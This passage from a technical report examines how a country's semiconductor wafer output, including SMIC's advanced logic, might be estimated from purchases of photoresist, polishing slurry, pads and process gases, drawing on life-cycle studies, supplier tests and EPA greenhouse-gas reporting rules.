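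Advanced patterning often puts a carbon layer and a silicon-based hard mask under the resist. If the fab spins both on as liquids, each exposure needs three coats, only one of which is resist. An analyst with separate invoices for resist and underlayers can treat them as separate inputs, but a combined figure for "lithography chemicals" would not distinguish them.

In another set of slides for investors, ASML (2024) puts the world total at 525 million wafer exposures in 2024, rising to more than 900 million in 2030. The 2024 total is about 44 million exposures a month, close to the 45 million coats a month in the hidden-line example for a single country. A country with a fifth of the world's exposures would make nearly 9 million a month. If each exposure took one coat, a hidden line using 800,000 coats a month would add about 9% to that country's total, instead of the 1.8% in the example.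 An increase of 9% is easier to detect, but still too small to detect with an estimate that has a 10% error.

### Patterning without EUV

SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints its finest layers with immersion scanners, which shine 193 nm light through a film of water. These scanners cannot print the finest patterns in one exposure, so SMIC builds them up in several rounds. The American Enterprise Institute says that a modern 7 nm logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and that fabs without EUV have to use double or quadruple patterning on about a dozen of the most critical layers. It estimates that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.

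The 80 steps may or may not already include the repeats. If they do not, doubling twelve layers brings the total to 92 coats and quadrupling them brings it to 116. If they do, as Jones's similar figure suggests, SMIC's wafer takes about 80 coats and the same chip made with EUV would take between 44 and 68. A range of 80 to 116 coats for SMIC's wafer means an uncertainty of about 18% either side of the midpoint, before considering how much resist each coat takes.

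Whether double patterning doubles the number of resist coats on a layer depends on the method. In one method, the fab exposes and etches the layer twice, with a new coat of resist each time. In another, called self-aligned patterning, it prints one set of lines, deposits a film on their sides, and removes the original lines, leaving two thin lines for each one printed. Repeating the process gives four. Most of the extra work in this method is deposition and etching, so the fab needs more gas but not much more resist, apart from the coats for cutting the lines to length.

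Fabs can use different patterning methods at the same node. According to the Belgian research centre imec, EUV greatly reduced the number of steps at 7 nm, but some foundries did not adopt it because there were several ways to print the same pattern. Two fabs selling "7 nm" wafers could therefore use quite different amounts of photoresist per wafer. An analyst estimating SMIC's output needs SMIC's own recipe, because TSMC's would be a poor substitute.

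### Which resists identify the node

EUV resist is the best sign of advanced production, but buying it does not show that a company makes processors, since DRAM makers buy it too. Using ASML's figures for 2025, 2 million EUV coats would be enough for about 100,000 advanced logic wafers or 400,000 DRAM wafers. DRAM makers also differ in which generations they use it for. Holland and Scott show that Micron made two recent generations, 1α and 1β, without EUV before first using it. To separate memory from logic, an analyst would need to know which fab received the resist or which formulation it was.

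Argon-fluoride immersion resist, used in 193 nm immersion machines, is much less specific to any one process node. Fabs use it at both 28 nm and 7 nm, and advanced fabs with EUV still use it for many of the less critical layers. The American Enterprise Institute describes SMIC testing a machine designed for 28 nm chips on 7 nm production. As an illustration, if a 28 nm wafer takes 10 coats of immersion resist and a 7 nm wafer takes 40, a purchase of enough resist for 4 million coats could mean 400,000 wafers at 28 nm, 100,000 at 7 nm, or a mixture.

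This is a serious limitation for China, where wafer counts are of most interest and SMIC buys no EUV resist for its advanced wafers. A resist made specifically for the finest immersion layers might help, but the analyst would have to know the exact product and what SMIC uses it for.

Older krypton-fluoride resists, made for 248 nm light, are also used at many nodes. The very thick kind that Samsung uses is a partial exception, because a large purchase of it suggests 3D NAND production. This could help analysts subtract memory from a country's total.

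Dry resist, a newer technique developed by the American equipment maker Lam Research, could remove EUV resist from fabs' invoices. A machine deposits a metal-containing resist onto the wafer from vapour instead of spinning on a liquid. Semiconductor Engineering's *Improving EUV Process Efficiency*, written while Lam was still developing the process, reports a five- to tenfold reduction in waste and cost. Lam's version also develops the pattern dry, so the fab buys less liquid developer.

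If a fab switched all its EUV layers to dry resist, its purchases of liquid EUV resist would fall to zero, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that it had stopped making advanced wafers. The chemicals that form the vapour would then become the node-specific input, and they might be a better indicator of wafer output. Because less is wasted, the amount a fab buys should depend more on the area and thickness of the film and less on how much an engineer sets the pump to dispense.

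This seems unlikely to happen everywhere soon. IRDS (2023), an industry roadmap, projects that conventional chemically amplified resists will remain the main type down to at least the 1 nm node, though it describes both wet and dry metal-based resists as promising. The wet kind complicates the estimate less, because fabs still spin it on as a liquid with upgraded versions of their existing machines.

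### How much slurry a wafer takes

Slurry use depends on three quantities:

slurry per wafer = flow rate × polishing time × number of polishes

Iyer, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Nozzle Hardware for Slurry Reduction During CMP*, give 200 to 300 ml a minute as the usual slurry flow during CMP, the polishing step. Benner (2024), in *Reducing CMP Process Mass Intensity*, gives a wider range of 100 to 300 ml a minute. Assuming 0.3 litres per polish and 41 polishes per wafer, Benner calculates that each wafer uses about 12.3 litres of slurry, weighing 12.4 kg.

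If each polish lasts one minute, 0.3 litres per polish corresponds to the top of Benner's flow range. At 100 ml a minute, the same wafer would take only 4.1 litres. His figures are not quite consistent, since he equates a 30% saving with 4.2 kg a wafer, which implies 14 kg before the saving. He also works for a company that sells slurry-saving equipment, so he has little reason to choose a low starting figure.

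The review *Approaches to Sustainability in Chemical Mechanical Polishing (CMP)* (Lee, Kim and Jeong, 2021) cites 30 to 50 litres of waste slurry for a 200 mm wafer. This is several times Benner's figure, even though the wafer has less than half the area of Benner's. Rinse water may account for much of the difference, because it leaves through the same drains. Anyone estimating slurry purchases from a fab's liquid waste would have to separate the slurry from the rinse water.

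Polishing time also varies. If the machine removes film unevenly, it has to keep polishing, with slurry flowing, until the film has cleared from the slowest part of the wafer. A fab that makes removal more uniform therefore uses less slurry per wafer without changing the flow rate or the product.

The number of polishes has generally risen with each node. The counts below come from Lee and colleagues, Benner, 2014 slides by the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries, and *CMP slurry optimization for advanced nodes*, by Manzonie, Buley and colleagues at the slurry supplier Dow.

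| Logic wafer | Polishes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Older processor, six metal layers | 14 | Lee and colleagues |
| Older processor, eight metal layers | 18 | Lee and colleagues |
| 45 nm | 12 | Manzonie and colleagues |
| Below 14 nm | up to 18–20 | GlobalFoundries |
| 7 nm | 22–28 | Manzonie and colleagues |
| 3 nm | 41 | Benner |

The 45 nm figure looks oddly low next to those for the older processors. Manzonie and colleagues count polished layers, whereas the review counts polishes per wafer, and a layer can need more than one polish. Copper wiring, for example, takes one polish to remove most of the copper and another to remove the barrier film underneath, usually with a different slurry. Twelve layers could easily require 20 polishes. An analyst who multiplied the number of layers by the slurry used in one polish would underestimate slurry use per wafer and overestimate the number of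 wafers.

The number of polishing steps is also rising for memory chips, both DRAM and 3D NAND. Holland and Scott expect about 30% more in 3D NAND as makers build each chip from more stacks, because each stack repeats many of the steps.

The type of slurry may be more informative than the total volume. Holland and Scott divide the market by the material that each slurry removes. Some of these materials, such as the metal in modern transistor gates, cobalt, ruthenium and molybdenum, are used mostly in newer designs. Manzonie and colleagues describe other slurries for the tall, thin fins in advanced transistors. A fab making 7 nm chips without EUV still has to polish those structures, so purchases of special slurries might help identify advanced wafers at SMIC, which resist purchases cannot do. They would not be conclusive, since memory makers also use some of the newer metals.

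### How far slurry use could fall

Most slurry never polishes the wafer. It lands near the centre of the pad, and much of it flies off the edge or hits the rotating head that holds the wafer. Benner cites research in which the wave of liquid in front of the head carried away 90% of the fresh slurry.

Iyer and colleagues, at the equipment maker Applied Materials, replaced the single slurry outlet with three nozzles spread across the pad. They cut the flow of ceria slurry by 50% to 75% while keeping the removal rate and the number of scratches about the same. With a silica slurry, they cut the flow by 40%. The nozzles can work at only 40 ml a minute, a fifth or less of the usual flow. Halving the flow of ceria slurry reduces the total cost of polishing consumables by nearly 30%, which gives fabs a good reason to adopt a similar design.

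Lee and colleagues review an earlier experiment in which a spray nozzle reduced the slurry flow needed by 21% in one comparison and 52% in another. Benner instead used suction to remove used slurry from the pad. In tests on a 200 mm machine, the ordinary setup removed 2,141 ångströms of film a minute with a slurry flow of 150 ml a minute. With suction, it removed 2,426 ångströms a minute at 100 ml a minute. Because the flow fell by a third and polishing was faster, the slurry needed to remove the same amount of film fell by 41%.

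These results come from suppliers' tests, often on unpatterned wafers, and fabs are slow to change a process that works. Iyer and colleagues still described a slurry flow of 200 to 300 ml a minute as usual in 2023, although engineers had been publishing better delivery systems for about a decade. But a large fab could adopt one of these systems within a year or so and buy perhaps half as much slurry for the same output, which could lead an analyst to underestimate its production.

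Slurry recycling is less of a concern. Lee and colleagues report that attempts to reuse slurry had not succeeded, because chipmakers cannot risk the scratches or uneven removal of material that used slurry might cause. A fab therefore uses each litre once, so slurry purchases are a reasonably direct measure of polishing.

### Why weight misleads

Suppliers often sell slurry as a concentrate, which the fab dilutes with water just before use. Manzonie and colleagues describe one such Dow slurry that works with 6% abrasive by weight, while conventional slurries for the same job need more than 12%.

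Suppose a supplier ships one tonne of concentrate containing 24% abrasive. A fab that dilutes it to 12% gets two tonnes of working slurry, which would be enough for about 160 wafers at Benner's 12.4 kg a wafer. A fab that dilutes it to 6% gets four tonnes, enough for about 320 wafers. A tonne of ready-to-use slurry would be enough for about 80.

The weight of abrasive purchased is also an unreliable measure, because the newer slurry does the same job with half as much abrasive. The analyst needs the product name and the dilution instructions, and a record of total weight includes neither. Holland and Scott avoid the problem in their market forecast by measuring slurry in gallons at the point of use, after dilution. They can do this because they study the industry's products in detail. Photoresist normally arrives ready to dispense, so the analyst rarely has to account for dilution.

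### Pads and conditioning disks

An analyst can count polishing pads, and the diamond-covered disks that roughen their surface, without correcting for dilution. If every pad lasted 500 wafer passes, 1,000 pads would be enough for 500,000 passes.

Pad lives vary far too much for this to work without inside information. Lee and colleagues cite an older case study with an average life of 250 wafers per pad and a range from 100 to 400. They say that more recent pads can last for over 2,000. The review gives the life of an evenly worn pad as:

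pad life = groove depth × usable fraction ÷ cutting rate

The cutting rate is how fast the disk wears the pad down. For example, if a pad's grooves are 0.8 mm deep and the fab replaces the pad once 75% of that depth has worn away, a pad wearing at 0.02 mm an hour lasts 30 hours. If a gentler disk halves the wear rate, the pad lasts 60 hours and the fab buys half as many pads for the same output.

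World totals suggest that the average pad is still closer to the older figure. Lee and colleagues estimate that the industry used 2.5 to 3 million pads in 2020. If fabs polished once for every two of ASML's 525 million exposures, they made about 260 million polishes, or roughly 90 to 105 per pad. Many machines use as many as three pads in turn on each wafer during one polish, which would raise the average to between 260 and 315 wafers per pad. The two totals are four years apart and the ratio of polishes to exposures is a guess, but a worldwide average of 2,000 wafers per pad is hard to reconcile with them.

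Disk life has varied just as much. Zabasajja (2014), at 3M, gave a baseline of about 1,000 wafers for one tungsten process and a target of 7,000. Fabs do not necessarily replace disks on a fixed schedule. Entegris, a disk maker, describes a commercial process that used one disk for 50 hours and replaced it when the wear rate or wafer evenness became unacceptable.

So pads and disks are a better basis than slurry for estimating wafer output only if the analyst knows how long they last in that particular fab. With that information, they would be a good check on the slurry estimate, because a new slurry nozzle or a different dilution may change slurry use without changing how quickly pads wear out. The slurry and pad markets seem to move together. Holland and Scott report that slurry revenue fell by 6.5% in 2023 and pad revenue by 6.6%.

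### Which is steadier

For logic wafers, resist use per wafer is less uncertain than slurry use. If a coat takes 0.4 to 0.75 ml and a wafer needs 70 to 110 coats, the volume is uncertain by about ±30% and the count by about ±22%. Treating these half-ranges as independent errors gives a combined uncertainty of about 37%. For slurry, a flow of 100 to 300 ml a minute and 22 to 41 polishes per wafer give 50% and 30%, or about 58% combined, even if every polish takes exactly one minute and the analyst knows the dilution.

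These error estimates are rough, and the one for resist may be too low. The measurements of small doses are 20 years old, and a modern fab coating larger wafers may use more resist per wafer. Even if the error is only 37%, an analyst would need to combine four inputs with errors of that size, all unrelated, to bring the combined error below 20%. Pads rank last among the inputs because their lifetimes differ by a factor of 20 or more.

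The order is less clear for changes over time. Resist per coat fell by a factor of about seven between Peterson's figures and the 2006 fab process, while the usual slurry flow stayed within a fairly narrow range. But slurry use now has more room to fall, because suppliers have demonstrated savings of 40% to 75%. Use of thick NAND resist is no steadier than slurry use, since Samsung cut its use of the resist by over 40% in what seems to have been a single round of changes.

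Resist and slurry are still worth using together, because the volume of resist per coat and the volume of slurry per polish change for different reasons. A wrong layer count, however, would skew both estimates.

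## Measured use of etch, deposition and cleaning gases per wafer

Gas use depends more on how much film the fab deposits and removes than on how many layers a wafer has. Most published figures come from life-cycle studies, which estimate a product's environmental harm by adding up the inputs and outputs of making it. These studies are mainly about emissions, and few list the gas a fab has to buy.

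### What the gases do

Deposition gases supply the atoms that make up the film. Tungsten hexafluoride supplies tungsten, silane supplies the silicon in silicon dioxide, and dichlorosilane supplies the silicon in silicon nitride.

Fabs etch oxides and nitrides mostly with fluorocarbons, such as carbon tetrafluoride and trifluoromethane. According to the EPA, they may also add carbon tetrafluoride to the oxygen plasma that strips resist, and may clean wafer edges with fluorinated gases. A single purchase of carbon tetrafluoride can therefore supply several process steps.

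The main cleaning gas is nitrogen trifluoride. A plasma breaks it into fluorine atoms, which turn the deposits on the chamber walls into vapour.

For a step that treats one wafer at a time, the basic calculation is the same for all three:

gas per wafer = flow rate × step time × number of passes

Tools measure flow in standard cubic centimetres a minute, which the analyst converts to grams using the density of the gas.

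### A tungsten film, worked through

As an illustration, a tungsten film 300 nm thick covering a 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 square centimetres, a volume of 0.021 cubic centimetres and a mass of 0.41 g. Tungsten hexafluoride is 62% tungsten by weight, so depositing the film takes at least 0.66 g of gas. The tool has to supply 1.33 g if half the gas reacts, or 3.3 g if only a fifth does.

Multiplying the gas flow by the time it runs should give the same mass. The patent *Process for CVD deposition of tungsten layer on semiconductor wafer* gives a conventional deposition rate of about 30 nm a minute, an old figure. At that rate the film takes ten minutes, and 1.33 g corresponds to a flow of about 10 standard cubic centimetres a minute. If the gas also runs for 30 seconds before deposition while the flow settles, the fab uses 5% more gas. If a faster process finished the film in one minute,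 the same 30 seconds could add 50%.

As with resist, taking a chip apart is not enough to determine gas use per wafer. It shows how thick the film is, but not what fraction of the gas reacted, which depends on the chamber and the recipe.

### Cleaning takes more gas than the film does

*Semiconductor DFE work at Berkeley* (NSF/SRC Center for Environmentally Benign Semiconductor Manufacturing, 2004) gives the amounts of gases used for one layer of silicon dioxide on a 300 mm wafer. The deposition took 0.63 g of silane, and cleaning the chamber took 7.96 g of nitrogen trifluoride, over twelve times as much. Another 0.07 g of silane, or 11% more, went into "seasoning", which coats the clean chamber walls with a little fresh film but deposits nothing on a wafer.

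Very little of the cleaning gas reacted with the material being removed. The nitrogen trifluoride contained about 6.4 g of fluorine, of which 5.89 g, or 92%, left the pump as fluorine gas and only about 5% left combined with silicon. The reaction therefore needs far less gas than was used, and actual use depends mostly on how long the operators let the clean run. At the 5,000 wafers a week assumed in the slides, cleaning after this single layer would use about two tonnes of nitrogen trifluoride a year.

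Operators often clean a deposition chamber once a certain thickness of film has built up, regardless of how many wafers it has processed. Suppose a chamber needs cleaning after every 2 micrometres of film and each clean takes 40 g of gas. If each wafer receives 0.2 micrometres of film, the fab cleans after every ten wafers and uses 4 g per wafer. If each receives 1 micrometre, it cleans after every second wafer and uses 20 g per wafer. Both cases use 20 g per micrometre of film. Purchases of cleaning gas are therefore better evidence of how much film a fab deposited than of how many wafers it finished.

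### Inventories for whole wafers

Krishnan, Boyd and colleagues (2008), in *A Hybrid Life Cycle Inventory of Nano-Scale Semiconductor Manufacturing*, modelled a 130 nm processor equivalent to a Pentium 4 on a 300 mm wafer. Their process has 195 steps, 53 of them unique. The gas data came mainly from recipes and from emissions measurements at Applied Materials between 2002 and 2006. They compared the atoms entering and leaving each step, and most steps balanced to within 10%. The fab inventory leaves out cutting and packaging because it stops when wafer processing ends, which is the right boundary for counting wafers. The model covers only one process, and they warn that recipes and the number of steps vary between products.

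*Life-cycle Assessment of Semiconductors* (Boyd, 2009), a thesis, extended this kind of inventory to seven generations of logic chip. It reports energy use per 300 mm wafer equivalent, and its gas tables presumably use the same basis.

| Node | Nitrogen trifluoride (g per wafer) | Carbon tetrafluoride (g) | Tungsten hexafluoride (g) | Silane (g) | Dichlorosilane (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | 20 | 47 | 80 | 8.4 | 0 |
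| 250 nm | 21 | 55 | 93 | 8.7 | 0 |
| 180 nm | 100 | 2.9 | 99 | 9.3 | 0 |
| 130 nm | 146 | 7.9 | 33 | 12 | 1.7 |
| 90 nm | 164 | 12 | 33 | 18 | 6.9 |
| 65 nm | 157 | 14 | 31 | 17 | 9.8 |
| 45 nm | 176 | 35 | 31 | 17 | 3.3 |

These figures read the gas entries in Boyd's thesis as kilograms, although the input tables are headed "g/wafer", because the entries make sense only in kilograms. Argon does not react, so all of it that enters the fab must leave, and the 45 nm tables list 1.92 units going in and 1.91 kg coming out. If the entries were in grams, the nitrogen trifluoride for an entire 130 nm wafer would also be about 2% of what the Berkeley slides give for cleaning after one layer.

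Reading the figures as kilograms is less convincing for liquids, since it would mean that each 45 nm wafer uses 253 kg of sulphuric acid. *Enabling climate aware process development for IC chip manufacturing* (Gallagher, 2025) plots the total material used per wafer for newer and more complex chips on a scale that ends no higher than 140 kg.

Silane use per wafer is the steadiest of any gas in the table, roughly doubling over seven generations. Dichlorosilane use rises almost sixfold between 130 nm and 65 nm and then falls by two-thirds. Tungsten hexafluoride use drops by two-thirds between 180 nm and 130 nm, as chipmakers replaced aluminium wiring and its tungsten plugs with copper. The same tables show tungsten slurry falling and copper chemicals rising over that interval. An analyst who extended the earlier trend in tungsten hexafluoride to 130 nm would have underestimated wafer output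 by about two-thirds.

The tungsten figures also fit poorly with the worked example. At 45 nm, 31 g of gas would be enough to deposit 23 films, each 300 nm thick, even if half the gas were wasted. A chip with copper wiring needs only a few tungsten layers, so either the tools in Boyd's model waste nearly all of the gas or the figure is too high.

### How far the studies disagree

*ForgetMeNot* (2025), a model of fluorinated chemicals in computer hardware, uses a typical figure of 0.005 g per square millimetre for each etch step at an Intel fab in Oregon. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, so one step would take 353 g. By comparison, Boyd's fluorocarbon figures total about 39 g for an entire 45 nm wafer.

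The chemistry is more consistent with Boyd. Removing a micrometre of silicon dioxide from the whole surface of a wafer takes at least 0.23 g of carbon tetrafluoride. Tools supply more than this minimum, but the coefficient as written implies about 1,500 times as much, which is hard to believe. If it was meant to be in milligrams, one step would take 0.35 g, which is much more plausible.

In *Climate-aware semiconductor manufacturing and what that means to lithography*, Gallagher, Ragnarsson and Rolin (2024) show a sevenfold spread in earlier published results on climate impact. They attribute it to differences in scope and data sources, to whether a study adds up individual steps or divides a factory's total, and to "creative" ways of filling gaps. The spread is in emissions per area of chip, so it does not directly imply a sevenfold uncertainty about gas purchases.

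Emissions are a poor guide to gas purchases because many fabs have equipment that destroys waste gas before it leaves the building. In the model that Gallagher and colleagues use, a 3 nm wafer causes direct emissions equivalent to about 640 kg of carbon dioxide without this equipment and about 130 kg with it, although the fab buys the same process gases in both cases. Krishnan and colleagues estimate that fabs without the equipment may emit four to five times as much greenhouse gas.

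Agreement between the two inventories that cover 130 nm can also mislead, because Boyd is an author of both and they probably share data. Averaging them would add little accuracy.

### The newest process models

The most promising source for advanced wafers is imec.netzero, imec's "virtual fab", which combines data on individual tools and processes with complete process flows for logic and memory. The results in Gallagher's slides run from 28 nm to A14, a generation beyond 2 nm, and include 7 nm both with and without EUV. That comparison would be useful for studying SMIC, because patterning without EUV needs extra deposition and etching. But the chart shows only total material and mask layers, without separating the gases.

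The public version of imec's model gives high-level results, while partners in its research programme can use a private version to explore the model in fine detail. A government might be able to negotiate access to the private version, which would probably improve a wafer estimate more than collecting another year of invoices.

Even the private version describes a hypothetical fab. imec (2025) cautions that the results depend on assumptions about yield, production volume, tool utilisation and die size. Google's *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025) relies on the same model and adapts imec's wafer data to Google's chips, so the two are not independent checks on each other.

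These sources give no gas-by-gas figures for the nodes used in AI chips. An estimate within a factor of two would be a good result for an analyst starting from Boyd's 45 nm wafer.

### Why stacked memory uses so much

Makers of 3D NAND deposit alternating layers of oxide and nitride, etch deep holes through the stack, dissolve the nitride, and traditionally fill the gaps with tungsten. These tungsten layers are the word lines, which select the memory cells. SemiAnalysis puts each layer of the stack at about 50 nm thick and the practical limit for one etch at 6 to 7 micrometres deep. Makers exceed that limit by building and etching the chip in several decks.

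Holland and Scott list 232 layers, which would be 11.6 micrometres thick in total at 50 nm each. If half of that thickness becomes tungsten, the wafer carries as much tungsten as 19 of the 300 nm films in the worked example. Depositing that much takes 13 g of tungsten hexafluoride if all the gas reacts and 26 g if half does, ignoring the holes and slits.

Cleaning gas use may rise even more. The slides do not give the oxide thickness in the Berkeley example, but if it was 1 micrometre, the clean used about 8 g of nitrogen trifluoride per micrometre of oxide. At that rate, the memory stack alone would need about 92 g, over half of what Boyd gives for all the steps of a 45 nm logic wafer. Boyd's thesis also has inventories for flash memory, but they predate stacked cells and would badly understate gas use today.

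A country's gas purchases could therefore double because its memory makers built taller stacks, even if wafer output stayed the same. As with thick resist, an analyst has to subtract the gas used for memory before estimating processor output, and any error in the memory estimate carries over into the processor estimate.

### Gas that makes no extra wafers

Test wafers use gas, and tools may also need it for cleaning and seasoning after standing idle. Much of this consumption continues when orders fall, so gas use per finished wafer rises in a fab running well below capacity.

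Suppose a recipe needs 150 g of nitrogen trifluoride per wafer, and test wafers and idle tools use another 1,000 kg a month. The fab then uses 170 g per finished wafer when it makes 50,000 wafers a month, and 200 g when it makes 20,000. An analyst who kept dividing by 170 g would estimate about 23,500 wafers in the slow month, about 18% too many. This error makes a downturn look milder than it was, and it could affect the estimates from several gases at once.

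Recipe changes can be much larger. GamesBeat reports that imec demonstrated an etch process for metal lines that cut process-gas emissions by about 94%. Part of that cut could come from switching gases rather than using less, so purchases might not fall by the same amount. But a fab that adopted the process might almost stop buying the gas an analyst was tracking.

Recycling is another reason purchases can differ from use. imec installed a system in its EUV cleanroom that recovers and reuses 70% of the hydrogen, according to eeNews Europe. A fab that recycled the same share would buy 70% less hydrogen for the same output.

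### From carbon-based gases to nitrogen trifluoride

Fabs used to clean deposition chambers mainly with carbon-based gases such as hexafluoroethane and carbon tetrafluoride. Many later switched to nitrogen trifluoride, partly to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. EPA's *Semiconductor Industry* explains that processes use nitrogen trifluoride more efficiently, so less of it escapes into the exhaust.

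"Efficiently" here refers to how much of the gas breaks down. In the Berkeley example, over 99% of the nitrogen trifluoride broke down, but most of its fluorine did no cleaning. A fab can therefore reduce its emissions while still buying large amounts of cleaning gas.

Boyd's figures seem to capture the change. Between 250 nm and 180 nm, carbon tetrafluoride use per wafer falls by 95% and nitrogen trifluoride use rises almost fivefold. An analyst who kept using the 250 nm figures would have concluded from the first gas that output had collapsed and from the second that it had nearly quintupled. That contradiction is easy to notice, but an analyst with invoices for only one of the gases might have believed the result.

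Another change of this size would probably come with some warning. Hess (2024), in *Chip Production's Ecological Footprint*, expects alternatives for chamber cleaning to take 5 to 10 years and those for dry etching more than 15. Those estimates are for entirely new compounds, however, and a fab can adjust the flow of an existing gas much sooner.

### Molybdenum instead of tungsten

A faster substitution is under way in memory, where makers are replacing tungsten with molybdenum because tungsten's electrical resistance becomes a problem as the layers in 3D NAND get thinner. Rivers, in *Enabling the Molybdenum HVM Ecosystem*, describes 3D NAND word lines as the most notable use of molybdenum. The leading molybdenum compounds are solids, which the fab has to heat into vapour.

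Samsung uses molybdenum in its ninth-generation NAND, according to Interelectronix's *Samsung's Adoption of Molybdenum in Gen 9 V-NAND*, which repeats a report in The Elec. Samsung first bought five deposition machines and planned to have twenty the following year. Mujtaba (2026), in *SK Hynix Races Samsung to 400+ Layer NAND, but Must Abandon Tungsten*, reports that SK Hynix was due to start mass production of a 375-layer chip without tungsten by the end of 2026. The Japanese memory maker Kioxia has developed a fluorine-free molybdenum process for word lines.

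If 70% of a country's tungsten hexafluoride went into 3D NAND and all 3D NAND makers switched to molybdenum, purchases of the gas would fall by 70% with no change in output. During the tungsten shortage of 2026, such a fall could also mean that fabs could not get the gas. The molybdenum compound would not appear on gas invoices if suppliers listed it as a solid chemical. An analyst also could not compare the two materials directly by weight, because a molybdenum film weighs only a little over half as much as a tungsten film of the same thickness.

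3D NAND's switch from tungsten to molybdenum might eventually make processors easier to count. Applied Materials' *Powering the Next Era of Contact Scaling with ALD Molybdenum* describes tungsten as the standard for transistor contacts through the 2 nm generation. Once 3D NAND no longer needs tungsten hexafluoride, a larger share of the remaining purchases will go to logic and DRAM. Purchases of molybdenum compounds would roughly indicate how much advanced NAND a country makes. This may not last, as Counterpoint Research reports that advanced logic fabs are already adopting molybdenum and that DRAM versions are in development.

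### Displays and solar cells

Factories that make flat-panel displays and solar cells buy many of the same gases as chip fabs. EPA lists nitrogen trifluoride, carbon tetrafluoride, trifluoromethane and sulphur hexafluoride for all three industries. This overlap matters little in the United States, where EPA estimated that display and solar factories caused only about 1.5% of the electronics industry's fluorinated emissions in 2006. It matters far more in China, which has large display and solar industries as well as the chip fabs that most interest analysts.

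Suppose a country buys 10,000 tonnes of nitrogen trifluoride, and makers of displays and solar cells take between 4,000 and 6,000 tonnes of it. That leaves the chip industry with between 4,000 and 6,000 tonnes, an uncertainty of 20% either way before the analyst assumes anything about use per wafer. Data on deliveries to a named fab avoid this problem.

A few etch gases are more specific to chipmaking. EPA's list includes hexafluorobutadiene, octafluorocyclopentene and difluoromethane for chips but not for displays or solar cells, though the list dates from 2010 and other industries may have started using them since. Fabs also use these gases in small amounts. Boyd's 45 nm wafer takes only 0.2 g of hexafluorobutadiene, so a small change in one recipe could considerably alter a fab's purchases of it.

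## Factory records that set gas use against wafer area

Most figures for gas use per wafer come from process models or from experiments on single tools. Larger American fabs report to the government each year how much fluorinated gas they used and how much silicon they processed. The reports are about greenhouse gases, but they are the closest existing records to a test of whether gas use can be used to estimate wafer output.

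EPA collects these records through its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. A chip factory must report if its process emissions would reach the equivalent of 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year without any equipment to destroy waste gas. When EPA wrote the rule, it expected this threshold to cover about half of American chip factories but 96% of the industry's fluorinated emissions. The reports cover fluorinated gases and nitrous oxide, but not silane, photoresist or slurry.

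### How a fab works out its gas use

A fab calculates its consumption of each gas from stocks, purchases and returns, using the mass balance described earlier. It doesn't normally weigh every cylinder it sends back. Instead it sets a trigger point, the weight or pressure at which staff replace a cylinder, and uses that to estimate the heels:

heels returned = heel fraction × cylinders returned × full capacity of one cylinder

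Suppose a fab buys 1,200 cylinders holding 50 kg of gas each and returns each one with 4 kg left. The heel fraction is 8%, so the fab returns 4,800 kg of the 60,000 kg it bought and uses the other 55,200 kg.

The current rule is in eCFR's *Electronics Manufacturing* (2010), the government's online text, which includes amendments up to July 2026. Staff who track cylinder pressure instead of weight must convert it to mass with the ideal gas law, corrected for the gas's compressibility. If they replace a cylinder more than 20% away from the usual trigger point, or more than 50% for cylinders holding less than about 9 kg, they must weigh it or measure its pressure. The fab must also recalculate the heel fraction, the share of gas left in a cylinder when it is replaced, if it moves the trigger point by more than 5%.

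These rules replace the default heel of 10%. With the default, the fab in the example would report using 54,000 kg. That would be 8% too low if the fab ran its cylinders down to 2%, since it would have used 58,800 kg, and 12.5% too high if it replaced them at 20%, since it would have used 48,000 kg. The error doesn't average out over more deliveries, because a fab treats all its cylinders in much the same way. A fab that switched from replacing cylinders at 20% to replacing them at 2% could also make 22.5% more wafers from the same deliveries, and an analyst with only invoices couldn't detect the increase.

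Cylinders connected to the tools cause a smaller error. The rule requires fabs to count any cylinder in use at the start or end of the year as full. If a fab has 20 cylinders of 50 kg each connected in January and 30 in December, and they are half full on average, the true stock rises by 250 kg but the accounts show a rise of 500 kg. Calculated consumption is then 250 kg too low, which is less than 0.5% of the 55,200 kg. An analyst with access to such accounts would have little reason to worry about the consumption figure, but would still have difficulty relating it to wafers.

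### From wafer passes to gas

Etching and chamber cleaning release different shares of the gas they use, so a fab that uses one gas for both has to work out how much each process uses. Most of the data comes from the software that runs the factory. For each recipe, the fab multiplies gas flow, running time and number of wafer passes, then adds up the results. According to EPA, fabs don't routinely gather pass counts, but managers ask for them when they want to find bottlenecks or reduce material costs.

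EPA's technical document illustrates the method with a hypothetical fab that uses nitrogen trifluoride for three purposes. It uses "nominal" figures in place of actual use.

| Process | Share of gas | Modelled use (kg a year) | Nominal use (kg a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber cleaning | 82% | 46,202 | 45,974 |
| Silicon etch | 17% | 9,561 | 9,514 |
| Oxide etch | 1% | 523 | 520 |
| Total | 100% | 56,286 | 56,009 |

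The two totals differ by 0.5%, but EPA made up the numbers, so they aren't evidence of how well such models work in real fabs. The example does show how one could work backwards from gas use to wafer output. If the fab made wafers like Boyd's 45 nm logic wafer, which takes 176 g of nitrogen trifluoride, 56,009 kg would be enough for about 318,000 wafers a year. But 82% of the gas is used for cleaning, so changing how often operators clean the chambers would alter that estimate far more than changing the etch recipes.

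Cleaning gas may be easier to compare between fabs than etch gas. EPA reports that more than half of the gas goes to chamber cleaning, while most of the variation between facilities comes from etch recipes. Companies treat their etch recipes as part of their competitive advantage and develop their own, using six or more fluorinated gases alone or in mixtures.

The original rule limited the difference between modelled and actual use to 5%, but only for the etching gas a fab used most. The fab also had to compare the two figures for its main cleaning gas, with no set limit on the difference.

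The text in force in July 2026 allows a difference of 20%, up from 5%. The limit applies to the fluorinated gas the fab uses most by weight, among those whose use it has to divide between processes. A fab can also combine two gases for the comparison, or avoid the model by measuring gas use with flow meters and scales.

The 20% figure is a legal limit, and many fabs may do much better. But the regulator allows that much error even though a fab knows its own flow rates, running times and pass counts. An outsider who claims to estimate wafer passes from one gas to within 5% should explain how.

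The check also tends to favour the model. Under the 2010 document, fabs run it while working at 60% or more of capacity, or in their busiest 30 days if they never reach that level. The current rule requires a "representative operating level". Neither version shows how the model performs in a slump, when test wafers and idle tools take a larger share of the gas.

### Estimating fabs that do not report

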